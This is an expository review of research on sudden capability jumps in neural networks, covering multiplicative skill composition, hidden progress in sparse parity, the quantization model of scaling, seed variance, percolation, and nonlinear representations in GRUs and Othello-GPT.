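Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, start from the same multiplication but attribute it to the task. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to draw a single shape on request. The shape was a circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small, giving eight combinations.

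Okawa and colleagues arrange these combinations in a concept graph, with a line between any two that differ in only one property. With three properties, the graph is a cube. The models trained on four corners: the large red circle and its three neighbours, the large red triangle, the large blue circle and the small red circle. Of the other four corners, three are one step from the nearest training example, and the small blue triangle is two steps away.

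The models learned the combinations in order of distance. Shapes and sizes were roughly right by the fourth pass through the data, but most images were still red at the tenth. Blue appeared in the combinations one step away at around the 20th pass, and the small blue triangle appeared rather suddenly at around the 40th. With a fourth property, background colour, the order again followed distance.

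Okawa and colleagues trained a probe for each property and scored an image by multiplying the probabilities that the three probes gave to the requested values. Suppose shape and size are both at 0.99. If colour rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the product rises from about 0.10 to 0.88. At first the model is drawing small triangles in red instead of the requested colour, but the average of the three probabilities would go from 0.69 to 0.96, which looks like steady progress by a model that could nearly do the task all along.

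They also offer a simple model of the timing. If a network has probability p of picking up a given skill at each time step, and never forgets it, the chance that it has all n skills after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.1, the chances develop as follows:

| Time steps | One skill | All of five skills |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 12% |
| 20 | 88% | 52% |
| 30 | 96% | 81% |

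Combinations that require more skills come later, but not by much. The chance of having every required skill passes 50% after 26 steps for ten skills and 48 steps for a hundred. A network that keeps learning single skills should therefore gain many combinations within a short period.

The formula assumes that the skills are independent, and it turns gradual learning of each skill into faster learning of the whole task. It does not explain why one skill is learned late. In the experiment, late learning of colour delayed success on the whole task until near the end, and the formula only reproduces that delay. If the four training combinations were equally common, triangles and small shapes were as rare as blue ones, so rarity does not explain why colour was learned last.

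Okawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of celebrities, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the properties. The models again gained abilities mostly in order of distance, but they produced one new combination before mastering some of the training ones, apparently because the data contained more women than men. The researchers warn against applying their findings directly to large models.

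### Progress that the error does not show

Networks can also suddenly learn a skill that has no obvious parts. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied sparse parity, a form of parity where only a few secret bits count. They trained many kinds of network on fresh strings. Typically, the error stayed near 50% for most of training and then fell rapidly to zero. The loss, the continuous quantity that training minimises, was flat for just as long, so replacing accuracy with a continuous score would not have removed the jump.

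Barak and colleagues found three pieces of evidence against the idea that the network tries weights at random until it happens on the secret bits. Random search would make some runs lucky, but none of their million runs finished far ahead of the rest. Runs that began from the same weights but received different strings also took similar times. Finally, if each unit were a separate guess, very wide networks should find the bits sooner, but learning stopped getting faster beyond a certain width.

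Training favours the secret bits from the first update. Suppose there are five bits, two of them secret, each written as 1 or −1, so that the answer (the parity of the secret bits) is their product. Suppose also that a unit is active when the five bits sum to more than zero. The first update to each of the unit's weights is proportional to the answer times that weight's bit, averaged over all 32 strings, with strings that leave the unit inactive counted as zero. For a secret bit, the answer times the bit is just the other secret bit, because a bit times itself is 1. For an irrelevant bit, it is a product of three bits, which is much less related to whether the unit is active. The first update therefore raises the weights on the two secret bits by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three by 1/16.

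In longer strings with more secret bits this difference is tiny, but it feeds on itself. Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network that divides the string into blocks, each with one secret bit, adds up each block with adjustable weights, and multiplies the sums. On average, only the weights on the secret bits change. With three blocks, each of these weights w grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so if all weights start at 1,

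dw/dt = w², and therefore w = 1/(1 − t)

For blocks of 100 bits, this gives approximately the following, where 100% is the time at which the weights would become infinite:

| Time elapsed | Weight on each secret bit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 80% | 5 | 53% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 96% | 25 | 98% |

Halfway through, the important weights have doubled and accuracy is about 50.2%. An experimenter would need about 250,000 test strings to distinguish that accuracy from guessing. Barak and colleagues prove that as the blocks get longer, the share of the time such a network spends with error above 49% approaches one.

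Barak and colleagues looked for the same hidden progress in ordinary networks by recording the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew throughout the plateau and distinguished these runs from control runs on pure noise. The measure is useful only to someone who knows what to look for, and they leave open how many natural tasks contain this kind of search.

Sparse parity also produced grokking when Barak and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on a small fixed set of strings. Hidden progress can also occur without memorisation. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually form useful internal features during a single pass through their data, before they suddenly master the whole task.

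### A smooth curve made of many jumps

Although particular abilities jump, a language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, along a curve called a scaling law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that the smooth curve is the sum of a great many jumps. They assume that prediction depends on separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most useful ones first, and the frequency with which the text calls for the k-th skill follows a power law:

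p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose each prediction needs one skill, and has loss b if the network lacks the skill and a if it has it. After n skills, the average loss exceeds a by (b − a) times the combined frequency of all the skills still missing. That combined frequency is the sum of k^−(α+1) over every k above n, which is close to n^−α/α. So

L_n ≈ a + c · n^−α

where c is a constant. Each new skill is a jump, but later skills are rarer and their jumps smaller, so the curve looks smooth. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the loss falls as a power of size with the exponent α. If a network instead needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, the exponent for the amount of data is α/(α + 1).

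Michaud and colleagues built a toy task to fit these assumptions. It contains 500 sparse-parity problems that share the same 100 input bits. The answer to each problem is the parity of its own hidden set of three bits, and extra input bits indicate which problem to solve. With α = 0.4, the most common problem appears about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common. Networks with one hidden layer learned the problems suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law.

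This shows that a smooth scaling law can consist of jumps, but it is much less certain that it does in language models. Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia models, a family of open language models trained on the same text. The loss of the six smaller models fell with an exponent of 0.083, which implies that skill frequencies fall with a slope of −1.08. To estimate the slope directly, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by how each would change the model's weights. One group consisted of numbers that continue a sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. This result is compatible with the theory, but also with many others.

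The loss on individual tokens tests the theory more directly, and fits it less well. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, as in the toy task, but for most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the latter depend on several skills. That is possible, but the theory is hard to refute if any gradual curve can be explained as enough small jumps. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

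Other papers question different assumptions of the quantization model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. In the model, a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn. The paper instead proposes that skills are learned in sequence, like falling dominoes, and each becomes learnable only after the one before it has been learned. With some training methods, the n-th skill is then learned after a time proportional to n. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* criticises the quantization model for treating skills as independent. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) removes this assumption in a new version of the parity task, where some examples require the combined parity of two problems, which depends on six secret bits instead of three.

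The model also assumes that each skill is learned suddenly. Barak and colleagues explain why this happens for parity. *Position* (2025) describes a more general explanation from Nam and colleagues, who gave a network ready-made functions for the skills and let it learn only how strongly to use them. Each skill then follows the S-shaped learning curve of a deep linear network.

### The same network with another seed

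Michaud and colleagues could not rule out that some of their sharp drops were noise, because they had only one run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters. In one, the models had learned to handle longer numbers, and in the other they mostly failed.

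This alone can create a jump. Suppose the chance of ending up in the better cluster rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% as networks get larger. Someone who trains one network at each size may see a leap from failure to success at any point, or success followed by failure, but the average over many runs climbs steadily. In the addition task, the most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. There was also a true threshold at three layers, below which networks never generalised. Most runs with three layers still failed, so training one network at each depth would usually have placed the threshold too high.

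Zhao, Qin and colleagues still found two clusters after they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. The scoring therefore did not produce the clusters, and continuous metrics do not always turn jumps into smooth curves.

To test this on language models without hundreds of full training runs, the researchers randomised the weights in the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then continued training it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached at least 25%, the level of guessing among four options. With more than 20%, all runs reached at least 25%. The loss on the questions also showed two clusters at 10%, while the ordinary training loss showed one. The experiment is limited because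 the models in the low cluster failed to give a valid option at all, so the sudden improvement was mainly in learning the answer format.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, instead studied complete training runs of Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. One task was to complete a repeated sequence. All the models of the two largest sizes learned it, but at different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. In each model that learned it, the probability of the right token stayed low and then jumped between one saved version and the next. These versions were 1,000 updates apart for most of training.

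Baherwani and colleagues then took the version saved just before the leap and forced 16 of its attention heads to attend as they did just after it. This recovered most of the improvement, although they changed nothing else in the earlier model. The 16 included a pair of induction heads. The researchers chose the heads by how much each one helped, so the result shows that the change in attention was enough to produce most of the leap, but not that those particular heads were necessary.

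Nobody knows the right attention pattern for English text, so the experimenters built a toy task where they knew it. A one-layer transformer read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each the parity of three of the input bits. Its loss fell in steps, and in the step they examined, two heads had together learned to attend to the three inputs for one output bit. When the experimenters biased attention towards the correct bits from the start, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. The hard part was finding the right bits, as Barak and colleagues had argued. Few toy experiments have such a close parallel in language models, though the language models were small and each language task was a single prompt.

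Seeds matter much less for overall performance. *PolyPythias* (2025) analyses ten runs at each of the same five Pythia sizes and finds highly consistent training, with a few outliers. The runs could still differ greatly on individual tasks, because an average over thousands of skills doesn't show which ones a given run has missed.

### Predicting a jump

If a jump can depend on the random seed, a forecast has to state how likely a model of a given size is to have the ability, and how well it will perform if it does. Averaging over many runs makes forecasting easier. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a general formula to the beginning of a sparse-parity curve and accurately extrapolates the rest, even though the error does not visibly fall for the first few hundred steps. Each point on that curve is the mean of more than 100 runs, and nobody can afford to train a large language model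 that many times.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) offers a way to predict these jumps with less compute. Fine-tuning a model on a task, such as school maths problems, makes the jump appear in weaker models than prompting does, and more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker models still. Measuring this shift makes it possible to estimate where the jump will occur without fine-tuning in future models. The shift also suggests that the weaker models had the capacity to learn the skill but had been trained on too few examples of it, as the quantization model would predict.

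Such forecasts are still unreliable outside controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple power law when researchers keep the training recipe fixed, but that emergent abilities, noisy metrics and differences in training frequently break the pattern.

### Which accounts compete

Schaeffer and colleagues and Okawa and colleagues both multiply the success rates of the parts, and both get a steep curve from gradual ones. They disagree about whether the steepness is a property of the measurement or of the ability, and that depends on what the model's output is for. If a model gets four of the five digits in a sum right, a researcher who wants to forecast the next model can treat that as evidence of progress, but someone who needs the sum can't use it.

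Neither account covers sparse parity, where a model learns a single skill suddenly and the loss also changes abruptly. Hidden progress therefore applies to different cases, and it can explain the individual jumps in the quantization model. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that every jump disappears under a continuous score, so the metric account does not conflict with hidden progress.

The main competing explanations are the quantization model and the view that most learning is gradual, even within individual skills. Both predict a smooth average loss, so more scaling curves will not distinguish them, but repeated training runs could. If a token's loss falls gradually because the model is acquiring several discrete skills, models of the same size trained with different seeds should fall into distinct groups by their loss on that token, depending on which skills they have. If learning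 is gradual, their losses should scatter around one value. The Pythia runs with ten seeds per size would allow a first test, although ten runs is a small sample for telling two clusters from one.

All these accounts also assume that a network can learn a skill in isolation or by combining other skills. Lubana and colleagues instead attribute some sudden jumps in performance to the point at which scattered facts join into one connected structure, as in percolation in physics.

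## Sudden learning as the joining up of a network of facts

Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers on an invented language in which only some words go together. The training sentences contain only a fraction of the valid word pairs. They propose that a network can fill in the missing pairs once the pairs it has met link up into one large cluster. The mathematics of such clusters predicts how the timing of this change shifts as the vocabulary grows, so measuring the timing could show that the explanation is wrong.

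### A narrower definition of emergence

According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), writers on language models use "emergence" both for sudden jumps in accuracy and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Lubana and colleagues call an ability emergent when performance jumps on a task that requires it, performance on several tasks jumps at the same time, and the jumps coincide with the network learning some regularity in the data-generating process.

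Tasks that improve together probably have something in common. A model that has just learned syntax, for example, should get better at every task that requires grammatical sentences.

The order parameter detects the regularity. When a gas condenses, its density jumps, and when a liquid freezes, its particles line up in a regular pattern, so density and how orderly the particles are serve as order parameters for these changes. In a network, the order parameter has to be separate from the tasks that depend on the regularity. Otherwise, anyone could explain any jump by saying that the network must have learned something.

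### The language

A program writes each sentence by using a grammar to choose a sequence of parts of speech and then filling in the words, which are arbitrary tokens. A typical sentence is "eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496", which has roughly the form of "old lawyer is very stoic".

The language has 900 entities (the subjects and objects of sentences) and 18,000 properties, divided equally among 10 classes. A class such as humans therefore has 90 entities and 1,800 properties of its own. Descriptive constraints determine which descriptors suit an entity, so "tall" can describe a man but not a telephone. Relative constraints determine which subjects and objects a verb can join.

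In training, each entity occurs with only 270 properties, a random 15% of those of its class. It shares about 40 of them with any other entity in the class. This overlap is the evidence in the training data that the two entities belong to the same class.

The network learns three tasks. In free generation, which makes up 80% of the training examples, it writes a valid sentence from nothing. In unscrambling, it puts shuffled words back in order, a task on which large language models have also improved suddenly. In conditional generation, it writes a valid sentence containing given words. The network is a transformer with two layers and two attention heads per layer. It trains on 128 new sentences per update for up to 100,000 updates, and the results are averages over three seeds.

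### Three phases of learning

The network starts to write grammatical sentences after about 100 updates. It also begins to put more individual words in the right place when unscrambling, but it still performs poorly on that task and on conditional generation.

At around 1,000 updates, when grammaticality first reaches its maximum, the network's sentences go from almost never respecting the relative constraints to almost always respecting them. Unscrambling and conditional generation improve suddenly soon afterwards, mainly on sentences that join a subject and an object with a verb. The network still gets descriptors right only slightly more than 10% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing among ten classes.

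The model learns the descriptive constraints last. At around 10,000 updates, the share of correct descriptors starts to rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, eventually reaching 30 to 35%. The other two tasks follow after a slight delay. The losses on the individual tasks also drop near the boundaries between phases, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the pattern.

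The last phase is an awkward fit for the published definition. The 2024 preprint by Lubana and colleagues required "nonlinear" improvement, but the version published at ICLR in 2025 requires "discontinuous" improvement. Learning relative constraints looks like a jump, while learning descriptive constraints is a change of slope on a logarithmic axis.

Lubana and colleagues argue that in this last phase the network generalises to pairs it has never met. They calculate that memorised pairs could account for only 15 to 20% accuracy at that stage. This argument is weak, because the check scores sentences that the network generates, and a network could get every descriptor right by using only memorised pairs. The probabilities the network assigns to sentences supplied to it are better evidence. Sentences with any valid pair, most of them absent from training, were almost as probable as sentences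 with training pairs, while sentences with mismatched words became much less probable.

### Percolation from the beginning

Percolation theory describes what happens as random links form between separate points. At first the points form only small clusters. Around a certain density of links, one cluster begins to include a sizeable share of all the points.

Here the points are entities and properties, and a link means that the network has met the two together. Because links only ever run between an entity and a property, the graph is called bipartite. Lubana and colleagues give a small example, which can be written as a matrix D:

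| | walk | stoic | ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network has never met a stoic lawyer. But lawyers walk, men also walk, and men can be stoic, so a route of three links leads from "lawyer" to "stoic". The product DDᵀD, where Dᵀ is D with rows and columns exchanged, counts all such routes, including those that double back:

| | walk | stoic | ring |
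|---|---|---|---|
| man | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| lawyer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entry for a stoic lawyer has changed from 0 to 1. The entry for a ringing lawyer stays 0 no matter how many more times we multiply by DDᵀ, because no route connects lawyers to ringing. In this model, a network can infer that lawyers may be stoic, but not that they ring.

Now suppose there are |E| entities and |K| properties, and each possible pair is linked with probability p. Anyone who follows a link to a property will find that it leads on to about p|E| other entities, each of which leads to about p|K| further properties. Every such round multiplies the number of newly reached properties by about p²|E||K|. If this factor is below one, the cluster soon stops growing. If it is above one, the cluster can spread through much of the graph. The threshold is the value of p that makes the factor exactly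 one:

p_c ≈ 1/√(|E||K|)

For one class, |E||K| is 90 × 1,800 = 162,000, so p_c is about 0.0025, or roughly 400 of the 162,000 possible links. About four in five properties would still have no link at that point, so the threshold marks where a large cluster starts to form. Above the threshold, the cluster's share grows from zero in proportion to p − p_c. Percolation of this kind therefore produces a bend in the curve, like the one in the last phase of learning, rather than a jump.

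### The prediction and the measurements

The number of links needed is p_c|E||K|, which equals √(|E||K|). Descriptive sentences appear in training at the same rate however many properties the language has, so generalisation should begin after a number of updates proportional to √(|E||K|). With four times as many properties, it should take twice as many updates to begin.

A simpler explanation is that the network needs a fixed number of examples of each property. With four times as many properties, each is a quarter as common, so the network would take four times as long. The test is therefore whether onset grows with |K| to the power 0.5 or, as this explanation predicts, to the power 1.

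Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800, so they did not test a fourfold increase. Over their range, percolation predicts that the onset moves by a factor of 1.6, and rarity alone predicts 2.6. They divided the number of updates by different powers of |K| and looked for the power at which the curves for different languages lined up where performance starts to rise. They also repeated the comparison with 1,800 entities and with two classes. The best exponents were:

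| Measure | 900 entities, 10 classes | 1,800 entities, 10 classes | 900 entities, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptors in free generation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rank of the right property in unscrambling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy in unscrambling | 1.5 | about 2 | 1.5 |
| Log-probability of the right sentence in unscrambling | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The result for descriptors matches the prediction. The relative constraints serve as a control because they should not depend on the number of descriptive properties, and the network learned them at the same time in every language.

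The match is looser than a single exponent suggests. For another measure, the average probability of a valid property in free generation, the curves lined up best with an exponent between 0.5 and 1, and 0.5 was better only when the researchers left the vertical axis unscaled. They also did not measure the size of the largest cluster, which percolation theory uses as its order parameter, because it is hard to define inside a neural network. Their description of the agreement as "a strong qualitative match" is fair.

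The simple model also predicts too early an onset. About a quarter of the training sentences are descriptive, so each update supplies about 32 pairs, or three per class. At that rate a class would have its 400 links after about 130 updates, but descriptors began to improve at around 10,000. Perhaps a pair has to appear several times before the network retains it. Lubana and colleagues assume at least four times when they estimate the effect of memorisation. If only pairs that have appeared at least four times count as links, and all training pairs are equally common, a class reaches the threshold after about 7,000 updates, which is much closer. But quadrupling the number of properties would then delay the onset more than threefold instead of twofold, so the simple model can reproduce either the timing of the onset or the exponent, but not both.

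It also assumes that the network can follow routes of any length. A two-layer transformer cannot follow arbitrarily long routes link by link in a single pass. It could instead learn similar internal vectors for all the words of a class, as Elman's network did for nouns and verbs, but percolation theory does not describe how training would produce them.

Unscrambling does not fit the theory at all. Four times as many properties would delay the onset eightfold with an exponent of 1.5, and sixteenfold with an exponent of 2. Lubana and colleagues got 1.4 with a different method, fitting two straight lines to each curve and taking the point where the lines met. They cannot explain these exponents, but they suspect that the network also has to build the mechanism that reorders words, and that this interacts with the complexity of the language. The preprint's main text mentions that the exponent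 shifts to about 2 with more entities, but the published main text does not.

It is also unclear why unscrambling should depend on percolation. In a short sentence about one entity, the parts of speech determine the word order, so the network has to learn that descriptor1496 is a descriptor, but not that it suits subj5. The network should take longer to learn the parts of speech of thousands of rare words when each is rarer, but that explanation predicts an exponent of about 1, which is also too low.

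### Looking for thresholds in language models

Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for such regularities in the saved versions of the Pythia models, starting with abilities that combine separately learned facts. No one appears to have published a direct test of the percolation threshold in these models. Such a test would require counting how often the relevant facts occur in the training text, and using several sets of facts of different sizes.

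The closest attempt concerns the length of a prompt instead of the length of training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" on an invented grid. They gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk over the grid and measured how much probability it assigned to valid next words. This probability rose slowly at first, then much faster once the walk passed a certain length. That length increased with the size of the grid, following a power law.

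Their order parameter, the total squared distance between the model's internal vectors for neighbouring words, reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb. In a version with words arranged in a ring, they also moved the current word's vector, along two directions, to the position of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the intervention. The layout of the vectors therefore affects the model's answers but does not fully determine them.

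Park and colleagues offer percolation as a possible explanation and call the analogy "still loose". Their graphs were small, and they say a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ at least a hundredfold. The grid task itself also poses a problem, because the links that a single walk has covered always form one connected piece, with no separate clusters to join.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often cannot flexibly use layouts they learned in context. A regularity can evidently form inside a model without improving its performance on every task that could use it, so we cannot tell from an order parameter alone which abilities are about to appear.

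Warning signs can still precede sudden learning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracks the ability to copy repeated sequences and the attention heads it relies on, which attend to the previous token. In Pythia and in two generations of OLMo, another family of open models, these heads formed before the copying ability. The researchers had fixed their criteria for OLMo in advance. In the older generation, the heads were in place by 8 billion tokens of training and copying by 12 billion. In the newer one, the figures were 1 billion and 21 billion. The delay varied too much to predict from the heads alone when copying would appear.

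Copying also does not behave as it would if it depended on a threshold in the data. Such a threshold depends only on which links have appeared in the training data, so models trained on the same text should reach it at about the same point. But in the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues examined, the timing varied between seeds, and larger models learned the tasks earlier on average. These tasks did not involve combining facts, so the result does not refute percolation for the tasks it was meant to explain. It does make a threshold that depends only on the data unlikely as a general explanation of emergence.

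Language models provide better evidence that related tasks improve together. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* compared the order in which models reached a fixed accuracy on its simple and composite tasks. The correlation averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. Tasks for which a model had similar internal vectors also had similar learning curves. The similarity between vectors predicted the curves of held-out composite tasks, explaining on average 68 to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But 22 of the 76 composite cases appeared before at least one of their component tasks. The saved versions of the models were also about 20 billion tokens apart, too far to show whether a group of tasks improved at the same moment.

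## How networks store information in ways that are not linear

To intervene on a network as Park and colleagues did on Llama's word vectors, researchers have to guess where in its activity a piece of information is stored, and most look for it in directions.

A network's activity at one point in a text is a list of numbers, often thousands, that defines a vector in a space with that many dimensions. In the word vectors of some early language models, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so one direction in the space seems to stand for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that success on such analogies depends on the test, with one well-known set of word vectors solving 75% of them in one collection and under 30% in a larger one.

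The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks store every concept as a direction, and the weak form is that they store some concepts this way. Many examples support the weak form, such as the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude of cities. But Lee and colleagues point out that nobody could refute it, because a defender can reply that any concept not stored as a direction wasn't one of the "some". They want every claim to name the model, the layer, the concept and the data, and to state whether the information is merely readable at that point or also used by the model.

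Much of the work on looking inside networks depends on the linear representation hypothesis. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results, so it can only read information stored along a direction. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activity to shift its output in a chosen way. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activity vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Using one, researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they strengthened it, the model began writing about the bridge. If a network stores something in another way, these tools may miss it, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it isn't there.

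### A list stored in layers

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, looked for a counterexample to the strong form in a very simple task. A network reads up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 symbols, then a marker, and then has to repeat the tokens in order. The networks were GRUs (gated recurrent units), which keep everything they have read in a single vector, the state. At each token, a GRU updates the state h with new content u:

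h_new = (1 − z) · h_old + z · u

The gate z has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each number in the state, which sets how much of the new content enters the state. While repeating, the network also receives each token it writes as its next input. The state held between 48 and 1,024 numbers (the network's width), and even the narrowest networks repeated 95% of the test sequences without a mistake.

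The first hypothesis was that the network stores each position in the sequence in its own subspace of the state, a set of directions that no other position uses. To test it, Csordás and colleagues ran a trained network on two sequences, for example "k d m c" and "b t a p", and copied the supposed subspaces for the first and third positions from the second run into the first. If those were the right subspaces, the network should write "b d a c". A search procedure chose the subspaces by rotating the axes of the state and assigning each rotated axis to at most one position. The network wrote the expected sequence in every test at width 1,024 and in none at width 64.

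The second hypothesis was that the parts hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. This would suit a network that receives its own output, because after writing "d" it could look up the pair that begins with "d" and write the second token. It would need something more for sequences in which a token occurs twice. Swapping pairs worked well down to width 256 and about half the time at 128, but the narrowest networks remained unexplained.

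The researchers then found that in a network of width 1,024, the gates for different numbers shut sharply at different times, which left each token in its own part of the state. At width 64, all the gates closed slowly and together, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. This led the researchers to their third hypothesis, that the network marks a token's position by its magnitude. They called this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next.

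Take two symbols with the vectors A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and let the first token enter at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.1. There are four possible sequences:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| A A | (1.1, 0) |
| A B | (1, 0.1) |
| B A | (0.1, 1) |
| B B | (0, 1.1) |

To repeat "A B", the network compares the state (1, 0.1) with both symbols. A is the closer match, so it writes A. It then receives A as input and subtracts it at scale 1, which leaves (0, 0.1). B is now the closer match, so the network writes B. The same procedure handles "A A", since subtracting (1, 0) from (1.1, 0) leaves (0.1, 0).

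A linear probe can read the first token from these states, but not the second. All four states lie on one straight line, and in order of their first number (0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1), their second tokens are B, A, B and A. A linear probe can split this line at only one point, so it gets the second token wrong for at least one state.

In this code, changing a token takes a step of the right length. Adding 0.1 × (A − B) to the state for "A B" gives (1.1, 0), which is "A A". The same step at full length would alter the first position instead. Csordás and colleagues tested the third hypothesis with edits of this kind, after learning a vector for each of the 30 symbols and a scale for each position. These are the shares of successful interventions, averaged over five training runs:

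| Width | Part per position | Part per pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

As a control, they fixed the two parameters that set how the scale changes from one position to the next. Success then fell to 21%, so the learned symbol vectors alone could not account for the result.

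Probe results on the width-64 networks are consistent with this. A linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences, and an ordinary nonlinear probe, which read all positions at once, recovered only 4%. A probe that removed one token at a time at the learned scales recovered 97%. So the researchers had to know roughly what kind of code to look for, because swapping the linear probe for a more powerful one would not have been enough.

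To check whether the search for subspaces can work in small networks, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that received no feedback while repeating, and therefore could not peel. At width 64 these networks repeated the sequences perfectly, and swapping pairs worked 95% of the time, so the search can succeed at that width. Lack of room could partly explain onion codes, because giving each symbol its own direction at each position takes nearly 300 directions, while an onion code needs only 30. But 64 numbers were evidently enough for a linear code when peeling was impossible, so the narrow networks' use of magnitudes depended on the feedback as well as on their size.

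The magnitude intervention can succeed on large networks that don't use magnitudes, so the 94% in the bottom row isn't evidence that they do. The intervention learns a separate scale for each of the 1,024 numbers in the state, and each scale can fall quickly or slowly from position to position. Since the gates of the large network shut one after another, a mixture of fast and slow scales can imitate them closely enough for the edit to work. Networks without feedback cannot use an onion code at any width, yet the intervention succeeded on them 98% of the time at width 1,024, compared with 41% at width 64. It is therefore informative about small networks but nearly useless for large ones.

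Csordás and colleagues note that an onion code could not serve as a general memory, because it gives access to a list only in order or in reverse, and that they found it only in small GRUs. They suspect that other gated recurrent networks use it, and that transformers could, but they tested neither. They also argue that large language models might be under similar pressure, because they represent very many concepts in comparatively few dimensions.

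Even an onion code is linear in one sense, because the network builds the state by adding vectors, and "B in second place" always contributes the same vector, 0.1 × B. But "B in first place" lies in the same direction, so reading along that direction cannot separate the two. Whether the strong form holds therefore depends on what "stored as a direction" means. It could mean only that the network adds a vector, or also that one can read and change the concept along that direction without disturbing others. Probes and steering need the second meaning, and under it the small GRUs are a counterexample.

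### Othello and the choice of description

In another well-known case, a code that looked nonlinear turned out to be linear. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs flips them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer, Othello-GPT, that learned to predict legal next moves from lists of moves, without any description of the board. Probes could still recover the colour of the disc on each square, and nonlinear probes did this much better than linear ones. The network therefore seemed to keep track of the board in a nonlinear code.

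Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same network and changed only the question. They asked the probe whether each square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move ("mine"), or held one of the opponent's ("yours"). These were the accuracies at the best layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
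| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that stage of the game would score about 62%.

The labels matter because converting "mine" and "yours" into black and white is a nonlinear calculation. If "mine" is 1 and "yours" is −1, and black's turn is 1 and white's turn is −1, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, with 1 for black and −1 for white. This is the parity of two bits, which a linear probe cannot compute because it can only take a weighted sum of its inputs. A nonlinear probe can compute it, so it recovered the colours through a calculation that the network did not need to do. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that "mine" and "yours" are the natural labels for this network because it predicts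 moves for both players in turn, and the rules for a legal move are the same for both once the discs are labelled this way.

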